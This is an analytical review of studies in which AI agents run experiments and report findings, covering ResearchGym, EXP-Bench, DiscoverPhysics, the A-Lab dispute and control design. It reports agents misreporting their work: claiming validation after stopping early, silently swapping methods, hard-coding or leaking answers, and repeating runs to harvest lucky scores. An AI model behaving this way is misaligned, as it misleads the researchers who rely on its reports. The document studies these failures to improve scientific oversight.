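*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a computational study in which language models tried to turn four research ideas into machine-learning papers with little human help. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

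The agents relied on single-seed experiments, which they ran only once each. The seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so chance can affect the result of a single run.

In one attempt, the baseline (the existing method that the new one was supposed to beat) performed 95 per cent below its established benchmark, but the agents tested their hypothesis against it anyway. Repeating the experiment with more random seeds would not have fixed this, because a new method can easily beat a broken baseline every time. The agents should have concluded that the control had failed and repaired it. In other cases, they reported "successful hypothesis validation" when the output was plainly faulty, such as a prediction error of exactly zero. Trehan and Chopra identified these faults by observation and did not count how often they occurred, and four attempts would be too few to estimate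 a rate.

An agent can also reach a conclusion before it has any results. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five computational tasks from recent machine-learning papers. They removed each paper's new method, left the older methods and the scoring code in place, and asked agents to improve on the older methods. In one run that involved training simulated robots, the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It made its optimistic statements after changing the code or starting a job, not after measuring a result. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training and keep the same approach.

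The main agent in ResearchGym used GPT-5 and had three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in only 1 of 15 runs, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. In that run, it scored about 31 per cent above the baseline on one measure and about 8 per cent below it on another, which average to the published gain of 11.5 per cent. Even on the first measure, the agent's average across its three runs on that task was below the baseline. One run can support ResearchGym's claim that agents occasionally reach a very high level, but not a claim that this agent usually beats existing methods.

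In the Johns Hopkins study, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026), chemists and a language model wrote recipes for 21 oxides, 12 known and 9 never reported before. The laboratory followed each recipe twice and used X-ray diffraction to identify the products. If neither the chemists nor the model succeeded, both received the results and wrote new recipes.

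Two trials of the chemists' first recipe for Ba₂CeO₄, an unreported target, followed the same written plan, but only one showed evidence of a new material. The researchers suggest differences in furnace temperature, humidity or starting materials, but they could not identify the cause. A laboratory that ran the recipe only once could have reached either conclusion.

The study's comparison of chemists and model also rests on few trials. In the first round, the model's recipes gave evidence of a new material in 22 per cent of trials on unreported targets, against 17 per cent for the chemists' recipes. With nine targets and two trials each, the model had four successes and the chemists three. After the second round, the chemists led by 22 per cent to 14, and Bassen and colleagues write that they outperformed the model at discovering new phases. But the 8-point gap is smaller than its standard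 error of about 9, so this conclusion was premature too. Because the chemists judged the outcomes, the study doesn't test how well the model interprets its own results.

Some models do look for noise before trusting a reading. In one of the simulated worlds of DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise to 50 per cent of the variation in the particles' paths. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that two identical experiments gave very different positions and planned longer experiments and repeated trials to average out the noise. Its explanations of that world still scored well.

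### Comparing runs that differ in several ways

When two recipes differ in several ways, an agent may attribute a difference in output to the change it had in mind and build on that conclusion. The catalyst recipes in GPT-5.1's first Liverpool batch also differed in several ways, which made this mistake easy to make.

Garikaparthi and colleagues list "non-comparable experiments" among seven recurring faults. Agents changed several factors at once or altered the evaluation, then kept making changes without knowing whether they helped. The list is based on reading the records of more than 35 runs but gives no counts, so the faults can't be ranked by frequency.

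In one case, Claude Code had to match images to captions in both directions. One configuration was right 79.0 per cent of the time when finding captions for images, but only 0.1 per cent when finding images for captions. A second configuration scored 79.26 per cent at finding images and 0.1 per cent at finding captions. The agent reported the two high scores as results of a single method, although no configuration had achieved both. The researchers rejected the result. Testing one fixed configuration in both directions would have exposed the problem.

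Runs that look like replicates in a table can also be different experiments. At Johns Hopkins, the language model's second-round recipe for Ba₂CeO₄ offered alternative routes. One trial heated the dry ingredients together and succeeded, while the other used a molten salt and failed. An agent that treated these trials as replicates would overestimate the noise and miss the possibility that the route mattered.

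An agent may leave out the comparison altogether. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 computational tasks based on 51 machine-learning papers. Each task had a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. The agents had to design and run the experiment and state a conclusion, and another language model compared that conclusion with the original paper's. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

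The most common fault in the conclusions was missing or underdeveloped content (26.18 per cent), followed by wrong interpretation (19.66 per cent). These appear to be shares of the faults at the conclusion stage, not of all attempts, because the figures for all the stages add up to well over 100 per cent. In one example of wrong interpretation, an agent claimed that a technique improved a compressed model but had not properly compared it with the same compressed model without the technique.

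Even correct conclusions often lacked a valid experiment, a problem that graders would miss if they checked only the conclusion. Some agents wrote plausible answers without running anything. Among the attempts whose code the researchers executed, 3.7 per cent passed an integrity check and had both a correct design and a correct conclusion. Only 0.2 per cent also had correct code that ran.

### Settling on the first approach that works

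Two of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at the same DiscoverPhysics world show how an early conclusion can determine which experiments the model runs next. The force in this world reverses direction at regular intervals. In one attempt, the model noticed in its first results that the particles' velocities were oscillating. It measured over longer times, fitted a law in which the force varied, and submitted the correct answer after four of the sixteen permitted rounds.

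In the other attempt, the model guessed from how particles moved over short times that the law was a constant force that weakens with distance. It then chose experiments over very short times, in which the force hardly changes. An error prevented it from fitting the law to the data, but it went on to even shorter times and submitted the wrong law after five rounds. Both attempts stopped early, and the successful one stopped sooner. The important difference was that the experiments in the failed attempt could not have contradicted the model's guess, so repeating them would only have strengthened its confidence.

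Wiemann and colleagues ran each model five times on each of eleven public worlds. Judged only on prediction accuracy, Opus 4.7 failed 30 of its 55 attempts and GPT-5.5 failed 20. Opus 4.7 then classified each failure by its main weakness.

| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handle particles that pass very close together | 2 | 8 |
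| Design experiments that separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matches its reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Know when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 had three failures from stopping too early. In one, it submitted an answer after two rounds. In another, it stopped after five, although its fitted constant was 0.060 and it had calculated a theoretical value of 0.159. GPT-5.5 had no such failures, but this is weak evidence that it judges better when to stop. If the three were spread at random among the 50 failures, they would all fall to Opus 4.7 about one time in five.

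An agent can use all its rounds and still commit too early to one kind of law, so the zero for GPT-5.5 also doesn't show that it kept considering alternatives. In a world with three hidden types of particle, GPT-5.5 fitted its law four times in a row with almost the same large error and did not try another kind. Agents can also conclude too early by mistaking noise for a real effect, but Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. In a world with invisible matter, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, and dismissed the excess as noise and chaotic motion.

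In ResearchGym, agents often kept patching the first method that ran instead of trying alternatives. One task was to teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined small add-on sets of weights with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old categories, though under different names. The GPT-5 agent's best accuracy was 80.4 per cent, below the 86.8 per cent reached by the baseline it had been given. This method was a sensible place to start, so the similarity alone does not prove that the agents stopped considering alternatives too soon, but continuing to refine it while it did worse than the baseline is harder to justify.

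A successful run may use a different method from the one the hypothesis describes. One of Trehan and Chopra's failed attempts was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular form of tree search. Training was so slow that only 1 per cent of the steps had finished when the coding agent ran into time limits, and it decided to rewrite the program around a simpler standard method. A good score from the new program would not have tested the original idea, but an agent that kept the old hypothesis in its record could have marked it as confirmed.

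Agents also misread missing output. Two ResearchGym agents did not run any check that could distinguish a slow training job from a crashed one. One started three jobs, saw empty logs, decided that the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. The other kept waiting for a job that had crashed. It checked the log at least six times over eight hours and saw that it had stopped updating, but suggested that the output might be delayed.

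### Proposed causes and how far researchers have tested them

The effect of limited budgets has been tested most directly. Garikaparthi and colleagues extended the best run on each ResearchGym task by 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. This counts against the idea that the agents only needed more time, but it doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure. They had already settled on an approach under the original limit, and they might have explored more if they had known about the larger budget from the start. In a few runs, agents said they were taking risks to meet the deadline.

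DiscoverPhysics gave models limits of 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds from the start. Opus 4.7's explanations and pass rate improved with each increase. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 with few rounds, but its explanations and pass rate barely improved beyond four, even though its predictions became more accurate. The extra rounds therefore helped Opus 4.7 revise its ideas, while GPT-5.5 mostly used them to refine its numbers. Opus 4.7 also submitted a wrong law with fourteen rounds unused, which a shortage of rounds cannot explain.

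ResearchGym also tested whether agents only lacked a good idea, by describing to them the core of the removed method. On the classifier task, the agent built a faithful version but reached only 78.5 per cent, still below the baseline, so better hypotheses alone would not have solved the problem.

Trehan and Chopra suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause. This training teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer an agreeable, helpful answer to a sceptical one, which could encourage a model to report success. Trehan and Chopra did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by giving the same results to versions of a model from before and after this training and comparing how often each calls a weak result a success.

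They also point to gaps in the training data, because published work rarely explains why an obvious approach failed. They quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on open problems with GPT-5 Pro and found models "overly confident in the power of existing methods". These gaps could plausibly explain why models commit too early to a familiar method, but this explanation is also untested.

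An agent may also stop too early if it earns credit for an answer but none for saying that the evidence is insufficient. Some benchmarks score agents in roughly this way. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes simulated tests of an agent called Albert at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In one test, Albert had to discover about five hidden rules in each of several invented worlds. The scoring counted correct rules and deducted nothing for false ones. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that an agent that stated three correct rules and two invented ones could score the same as an agent that stated only the three correct ones. They did not test whether penalizing false rules would make the models more cautious.

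EXP-Bench provides an indirect test of whether making agents work longer improves their conclusions. Agents using a system called OpenHands often stopped early, while those using IterativeAgent, which its designers had set up to discourage this, often took the full 40 minutes. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model in both, 13.8 per cent of conclusions were correct with OpenHands and 2.2 per cent with IterativeAgent. Making the agents continue evidently did not improve their conclusions, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

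Stopping early can also be reasonable when extra experiments are penalized. In another of Albert's simulated tests, the agent mixed 40 ingredients to find the best possible alloy, using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the fifteenth reduced its score. When the agents could write their own analysis code, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 about 159. Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average but incurred a much larger penalty. Whether 35 experiments are enough depends on the penalty for running another and on what the agent then claims.

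### Whether efficient experiments mean sound verdicts

In a newer computational benchmark, a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or improving a language model. The model under test designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

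Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. Opus 5.5 declined one task, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gave almost the same figure. Picking the best of several human attempts makes the standard harder to beat, so it does not exaggerate the model's lead.

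TasteVal guards against one kind of lucky result. During an attempt, the model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from a separate set that it never sees. A submission that did well on the first set only by chance will tend to score lower on the second. However, nobody repeats the training run that produced the submission, so the check is like measuring a promising sample again with a fresh instrument rather than making a new sample from the same recipe.

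Efficiency on this scale is some evidence of good judgement, because an agent that misreads its results will often waste its next experiments, which should lower its score. Opus 5.5 probably makes fewer mistakes that waste experiments than the older models in ResearchGym and EXP-Bench did.

But a wrong conclusion doesn't always lower an agent's score, because TasteVal scores the submission and not the agent's explanation of why it works. Suppose an agent changes two settings at once, the score rises, and the agent attributes the gain to the wrong one. If it keeps both settings, its submission is just as good as if it had understood the cause. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. An agent in a chemistry laboratory with slow, noisy measurements has fewer chances to discover that it was wrong.

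DiscoverPhysics scores predictions and explanations separately, and a model can do better on one than the other. On the eleven public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the standard for predictions in 64 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 45 per cent. When Wiemann and colleagues also required a good explanation and used all 22 worlds, Opus 4.7 did better, with 26.4 per cent against 21.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The change of worlds may explain part of the reversal, but GPT-5.5 also had the smaller prediction error across all 22 and a slightly lower average score for its explanations.

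They also cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who analysed agents in eight scientific fields and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of their reasoning records, even though some reached correct answers. Both studies used models older than Opus 5.5, so the gap between results and reasoning may have narrowed since.

In one attempt, the open model Qwen3.5 predicted new paths almost perfectly using the wrong law. It concluded that a force weakened with the square of distance, but the force followed a different kind of law and weakened more slowly at long range, so the explanation earned only 5 points out of 10. The prediction score would have given the agent no reason to run another experiment.

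## Final reports that claim more than the record supports

An agent writes its final report from a log that may run to thousands of lines, so it has to leave nearly everything out. Some of what it omits would have changed the reader's mind, so the report can overclaim even when every log entry is accurate.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, treat claims that go beyond the record as a separate kind of failure. Their review of automated experiments separates three questions: whether the robot carried out the intended experiment, whether the result changed a belief or the next experiment, and whether the record supports the claim. A laboratory can improve on the first two, and work faster, without its claims becoming any better supported.

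### One log entry, five versions

Suppose an agent tests whether a dispersant called K raises hydrogen output. This log entry is invented:

> The plan was six vials with K and six without, each lit for 60 minutes. Lamp time ran short, so every vial had 15 minutes. The rates with K were 128, 109, 102, 97, 31 and 27 micromoles per hour. The last two vials with K clumped. The rates without K were 104, 99, 101, 96, 103 and 97 micromoles per hour.

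The six vials with K average 82 and the six without it average 100, so K looks unreliable at best. Four small edits turn this entry into a recommendation for K. Each version in the table keeps the edits from the rows above it.

| Edit | Sentence in the invented report |
|---|---|
| None | "With 15 minutes of light instead of the planned 60, vials with K averaged 82 and vials without it averaged 100. Two of the six vials with K clumped." |
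| Failed runs drop out | "With 15 minutes of light instead of the planned 60, vials with K averaged 109 and vials without it averaged 100." |
| The best value replaces the average | "With 15 minutes of light instead of the planned 60, K gave 128, against 100 without it." |
| The reduced protocol goes unmentioned | "K gave 128, against 100 without it." |
| A local result becomes a general rule | "Dispersants raise hydrogen output by 28 per cent." |

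It is right to drop a run that failed for a reason unrelated to K, such as a leaking cap that let hydrogen escape. But K may have caused the clumping, in which case the two low readings are part of its effect. Even without those readings, K's lead of 9 is only about 1.3 standard errors.

The next edit compares the highest of six readings with an average, which introduces the winner's curse into the report. Omitting the shorter illumination time also matters, because clumping may take time and a full hour of light might have ruined more vials. The last sentence generalizes from one dose of one dispersant, tested with one catalyst, to dispersants in general.

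A reader who checks the final figure will find the 128 in the log and can calculate the 100 from it. Registering the hypothesis and the rule for excluding runs before the results arrive would make the early edits easier to catch, but it would not stop the agent from generalising.

### Experiments that shrink without notice

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents alter experiments without reporting it. The experiments were entirely computational. Agents had to reproduce 30 published studies from 12 areas of machine learning within a limited computing budget. An agent that runs short of memory or time may use less data, train for fewer steps or replace a difficult component with a trivial one, and the program still finishes and produces a plausible score.

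The audit system, ABE-Ralph, starts from a structured file called a contract, which lists the paper's claims, the data, the required components, the methods to compare against and the computing budget. The contract also limits how the agent may respond to problems. For example, if the program runs out of memory, the agent may process the images in smaller groups, but it may not shrink them from 256 pixels across to 64.

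ABE-Ralph makes three checks after a run. A numerical check tests whether the method beats or loses to its rival as it did in the original paper, and whether its score is close to the published one. A semantic check compares the code and the execution logs with the hypothesis, to catch shortcuts such as answers written directly into the program. A structural check compares the program's components with those of the original method. A run counts as clean only if it passes all three.

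Thirteen of the 30 runs were clean. The other 17 had 33 faults between them:

| Fault | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | It tested one of three required configurations and skipped the comparison with other methods |
| It changed the protocol silently | 6 | It trained a model from scratch after failing to download the pretrained version |
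| It replaced the core method | 5 | It looked up matching text when the text generator would not run |
| The small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | Simple networks beat the method that wins at full size |
| It stored correct values under the wrong names | 2 | A checking program could not find the scores |

Yu and colleagues also report a "robust execution rate" of 93 per cent, so a program that runs to the end is poor evidence that the agent did the planned experiment. Silent changes occurred in six of 30, or 20 per cent, but the sample is too small for a precise rate, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly 8 to 39 per cent. The count also depends on the audit, which classes a run as clean if its shortcut gets past all three checks. Misnamed values are a clerical fault and wouldn't mislead anyone about the science.

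The average quality score fell by 5.5 points from 44.2 when Yu and colleagues switched off the semantic check, by 1.6 points when they switched off the structural check, and by only 0.7 when they switched off the numerical check. They conclude that checking the numbers gives little protection, since a shortcut can produce good numbers. These scores measure the overall quality of the reproductions, so they are only indirect evidence of how many faults each check catches.

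The runs in which the small scale reversed the conclusion needed experiments large enough to test the claim. Disclosing the scale would not be enough, because an agent can state that it used little data and still wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

In a robotic laboratory, the machine's record could be used in place of the code. Software could compare the 60 minutes of light in the plan with the 15 minutes in the lamp's log and automatically add the difference to the report. Judging whether 15 minutes is enough to test the claim would require knowledge of the chemistry. An open-ended search has no published original, so the record would have to be compared with the plan that the agent or its supervisors wrote before the batch.

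### Tracing numbers to their files

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, describes a much larger experiment. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents working for 35 human laboratories wrote 936 computational studies, mostly about small language models. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

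In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections, often within hours. This shows that agents can withdraw a claim without a human telling them to. We can't tell from these counts what share of their errors the agents caught, because the other 42 may have made no mistakes or may have missed them. The first laboratory had a structured system for replicating results, so its figure may not apply to the other 34 laboratories.

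A reported number can match the saved file even when the file is wrong. One laboratory founded a journal whose editor, an agent, read the code behind three submissions. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A ledger would not expose the third fault, because the paper and the saved file would agree. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

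The journal's referees usually read only the text. Their 1,408 reviews cost about four cents each, but they could barely tell good papers from bad. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation.

Testing criticisms by running code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those they had called minor did so in 24 of 120. A reader who ignored the minor criticisms would therefore have missed about a quarter of those that overturned the conclusion.

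The agents were weakest at interpreting their results. Overclaiming persisted even though the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones and only 22.6 per cent of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated the result as proof that no effect existed. GPT-5.1's false "plateau" in Liverpool was also an unsupported claim of no difference. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, though the ledger entry for every plotted point could have been correct.

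In a blinded comparison with 202 matched human preprints, two Gemini models scored the agents' papers 2.08 points higher on a 10-point scale for how well their claims fitted their evidence. The whole advantage came from the first laboratory. The judges also read only the text, so they could have missed faulty code behind a careful-sounding paper.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines nine other research agents and finds that most of the unsupported numbers in their papers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. The 128 in the invented report is an example, since it describes one vial but appears as the effect of K. A program that only searches the files for a number will accept almost all such errors.

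A stricter checker tried to trace each number to the result it was supposed to describe. The claims it certified were nearly always sound, but most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable. A failed check of this kind is therefore a reason to re-examine the claim, not proof that it is false.

A laboratory can plant errors to measure how many its automated auditor misses. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took 50 claims from each of three research systems, corrupted the same number in each set and had auditing agents look for the corrupted claims in the records. For example, the auditors found only 7 of 9 inflated scores.

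### The A-Lab's 41 materials

A claim can also be wrong even when the raw measurements are sound and the protocol is public. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that Berkeley's A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. One program matched the pattern to possible structures. Another adjusted a model of each structure until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

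Language models had only a small part in this. Models trained on text from 24,304 publications found known materials similar to each target and suggested recipes based on them. Other kinds of machine learning set the temperatures and read the diffraction patterns, and a separate algorithm based on reaction energies improved recipes that failed. The paper does not describe a general-purpose language model judging the results or writing the claims. The case is therefore an earlier example of trusting automated interpretation too much, and the people who wrote the paper were responsible for the claim. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments.

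Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the 41 materials and two more that the Berkeley team had made with human help. They concluded that none was new. The Berkeley team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of them:

| Problem | Materials affected |
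|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The model fitted the diffraction pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| The identification was correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns where atoms sit in a crystal. For one oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the structure predicted in the database puts tin and antimony in fixed, separate positions. In the 1980s, chemists had reported a version in which the two elements share the same positions at random. Their calculated diffraction patterns are almost identical, so a good fit to the predicted structure is no evidence against the reported one.

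Repeating the synthesis would give the same ambiguous diffraction pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data equally well. Diffraction can sometimes distinguish a new material from a known one. For example, the predicted form of one magnesium nickel oxide should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which the A-Lab's pattern lacks. The critics worked from digitised copies of the published graphs and do not claim that their own fits are final.

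Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement," he wrote in a post quoted by Chemistry World (2024). He added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and he supplied further data to support the syntheses. VentureBeat describes these data as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. That would help to show that the robot had made something close to its target, but it could not show whether the compounds were ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements.

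In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues narrowed the claim. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their statements about novelty, which had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. The journal had reviewers assess the new analysis.

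These 36 are not the same 36 materials that Leeman and colleagues criticised, and the two groups use different standards. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, whereas Leeman and colleagues count a known disordered version as a failure to make the predicted new material. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make most of the compounds it aims for, but not the claim of 41 discoveries. The corrected paper notes that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

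The result also looks more impressive when success is counted by target rather than by recipe. The A-Lab eventually made 63 per cent of its targets, but only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes it tried produced the target. The paper gives both figures. A summary that gave only the first would leave out how often a single attempt failed.

*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, "guided by natural-language models", despite the dispute over the original claim. A reader could easily take the quoted phrase to mean that a language model had run the laboratory.

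### A disputed discovery in biology

Novelty was again in dispute in September 2026, this time over a finding by language-model agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Anthropic wrote that its model had found a system with similar properties "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

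For their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude agents search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out a family of these enzymes in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units of about 200 DNA letters each. The session transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Data from an infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria show that the virus copies the repeats into RNA, but the system's function is still unknown.

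According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The summary quotes no one who doubts that the pattern exists.

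Part of this disagreement is about wording. The technical report concludes that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", a weaker claim than the announcement's headline. Biologists often call a new gene family a discovery before they know its function, so the headline is defensible if readers understand that only the pattern is new. The comparison with CRISPR makes them less likely to understand this, because many readers know CRISPR for what it does.

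Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a different objection. He said his team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's group had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this.

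The published record supports the existence of the pattern but can't establish who found it first, because a search of papers and databases would miss another team's unpublished work. Dated files from the Copenhagen team could establish priority. The transcripts show how Claude noticed the repeats during the search, but not whether related material had influenced the model's training. Testing the suspicion about the conversations would require Anthropic's records of its training data.

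## Replicates, controls and anchors inside the loop

The laboratory has to plan control runs before a batch starts, because the batch is over by the time one of its results looks interesting. A careful final report can't make up for missing controls. Like the earlier calculations, the examples below assume batches of 16 vials, a true yield near 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 15.

### Six controls and their blind spots

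To estimate noise before the search begins, the laboratory runs one recipe several times and calculates the standard deviation of the results. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, warn that back-to-back repeats can give a biased estimate. They suggest running a random recipe before each repeat, which is closer to a real search. Eight repeats give only a rough estimate. If their standard deviation is 15, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 10 to 31. Running eight recipes twice each is about as precise as running one recipe nine times, and it averages over recipes that may differ in noise.

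A noise estimate helps the agent avoid mistaking ordinary scatter for an effect, but it can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. In simulations of biological networks with one, three and six replicates, *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* found that extra replicates made the estimates more precise but no more accurate.

Including anchors in every batch can reveal drift, such as a fading lamp, but two anchor vials per batch detect only large shifts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15, the true yield would have to shift by about 42 between two batches for an 80 per cent chance of detection. A recipe with less variable yields makes a better anchor. With a standard deviation of 3, as in the Liverpool team's five repeats of an earlier recipe, two vials per batch could detect a shift of about 8. Anchors can't reveal drift that doesn't affect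 them, such as the decay of an ingredient they don't contain.

A matched control runs in the same batch as the recipe under test and differs only in the ingredient in question, with water replacing its volume. Shifts that affect both recipes equally cancel out in the comparison, which prevents the agent from crediting the ingredient with a gain that has another cause.

Controls don't cancel every difference between laboratories or between lots of material. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* compares mouse strains across three laboratories. If every mouse in one laboratory is heavier by the same amount, comparisons between strains there are unaffected. But the gap between two strains can vary from one laboratory to another, and a control in a single laboratory can't reveal that. Similarly, a surfactant might help one lot of catalyst and not the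 next.

**Random order and position.** If the robot always puts the control vials at the dim end of the lamp, every replicate repeats the same bias. Shuffling the vials turns that bias into extra noise, which replicates can average out. Chance can still put most of the controls in one area, so it is safer to divide the area under the lamp into zones and place equal numbers of each recipe in each. Shuffling within a batch doesn't correct a fault that affects the whole batch.

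Changing one ingredient at a time or using a factorial design prevents the agent from confusing the effects of two changes. A factorial design tests every combination, which for ingredients A and B means four recipes: neither, A alone, B alone and both. With four vials of each, the agent estimates the effect of A by comparing the eight vials that contain it with the eight that don't, with a standard error of 7.5. Changing one ingredient at a time would split the 16 vials among three recipes and give a standard error of about 9.

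The factorial design can also reveal ingredients that work only in combination, although the standard error for that interaction is 15. Neither design measures the effect of ingredients left out of it, and testing an ingredient at two amounts can't show that the best amount lies between them.

To confirm a result, the robot should weigh and mix the recipe again, ideally from new stock solutions, because measuring the same vial twice tests only the instrument. Fresh vials expose lucky readings and one-off dispensing mistakes, but not faults that affect both runs, such as a saturated detector.

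### Repeats that do not confirm anything

Retrying a failed measurement does not count as a confirmation run. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent whose software sends a result to the optimiser only if the measurement passes a quality check. One recipe failed twice because a signal peak was too wide. The human operator asked for another try, and the agent started a third attempt, which it said would be the last. If that attempt passed, the optimiser would receive one acceptable reading and neither of the failures. The check keeps bad measurements out, but if the recipe itself causes wide peaks, repeated retries would hide the problem. The laboratory should set the number of retries in advance and keep the failures in the log.

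An agent may also repeat a recipe to get a lucky reading. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 directed a robot that mixed dyes to match a target's light absorption. In all three of its 48-run campaigns, the model decided that the remaining error was noise, then repeated nearly identical mixtures so that a favourable reading would raise its score. In one campaign it ran simulations to work out how best to do this, but its score did not improve.

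The model also checked for drift, so it was evidently accounting for variation in readings. But the study tracked each campaign by its best reading so far, which made a lucky reading count as progress. It also counted a target as matched as soon as one reading fell within the instrument's error, without a confirmation run. Scoring the average of fresh runs of one nominated mixture would remove the reward for lucky readings.

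### Repeats on one day and replication elsewhere

*A bioassay method validation framework for laboratory and semi-field tests*, which covers tests of mosquito-control products, defines precision at several levels. Repeatability is agreement among repeats under the same conditions within a day. Intermediate precision covers different days and operators in one laboratory, and reproducibility is agreement between laboratories. Repeats that a robot runs in one afternoon measure only repeatability, no matter how many vials it uses.

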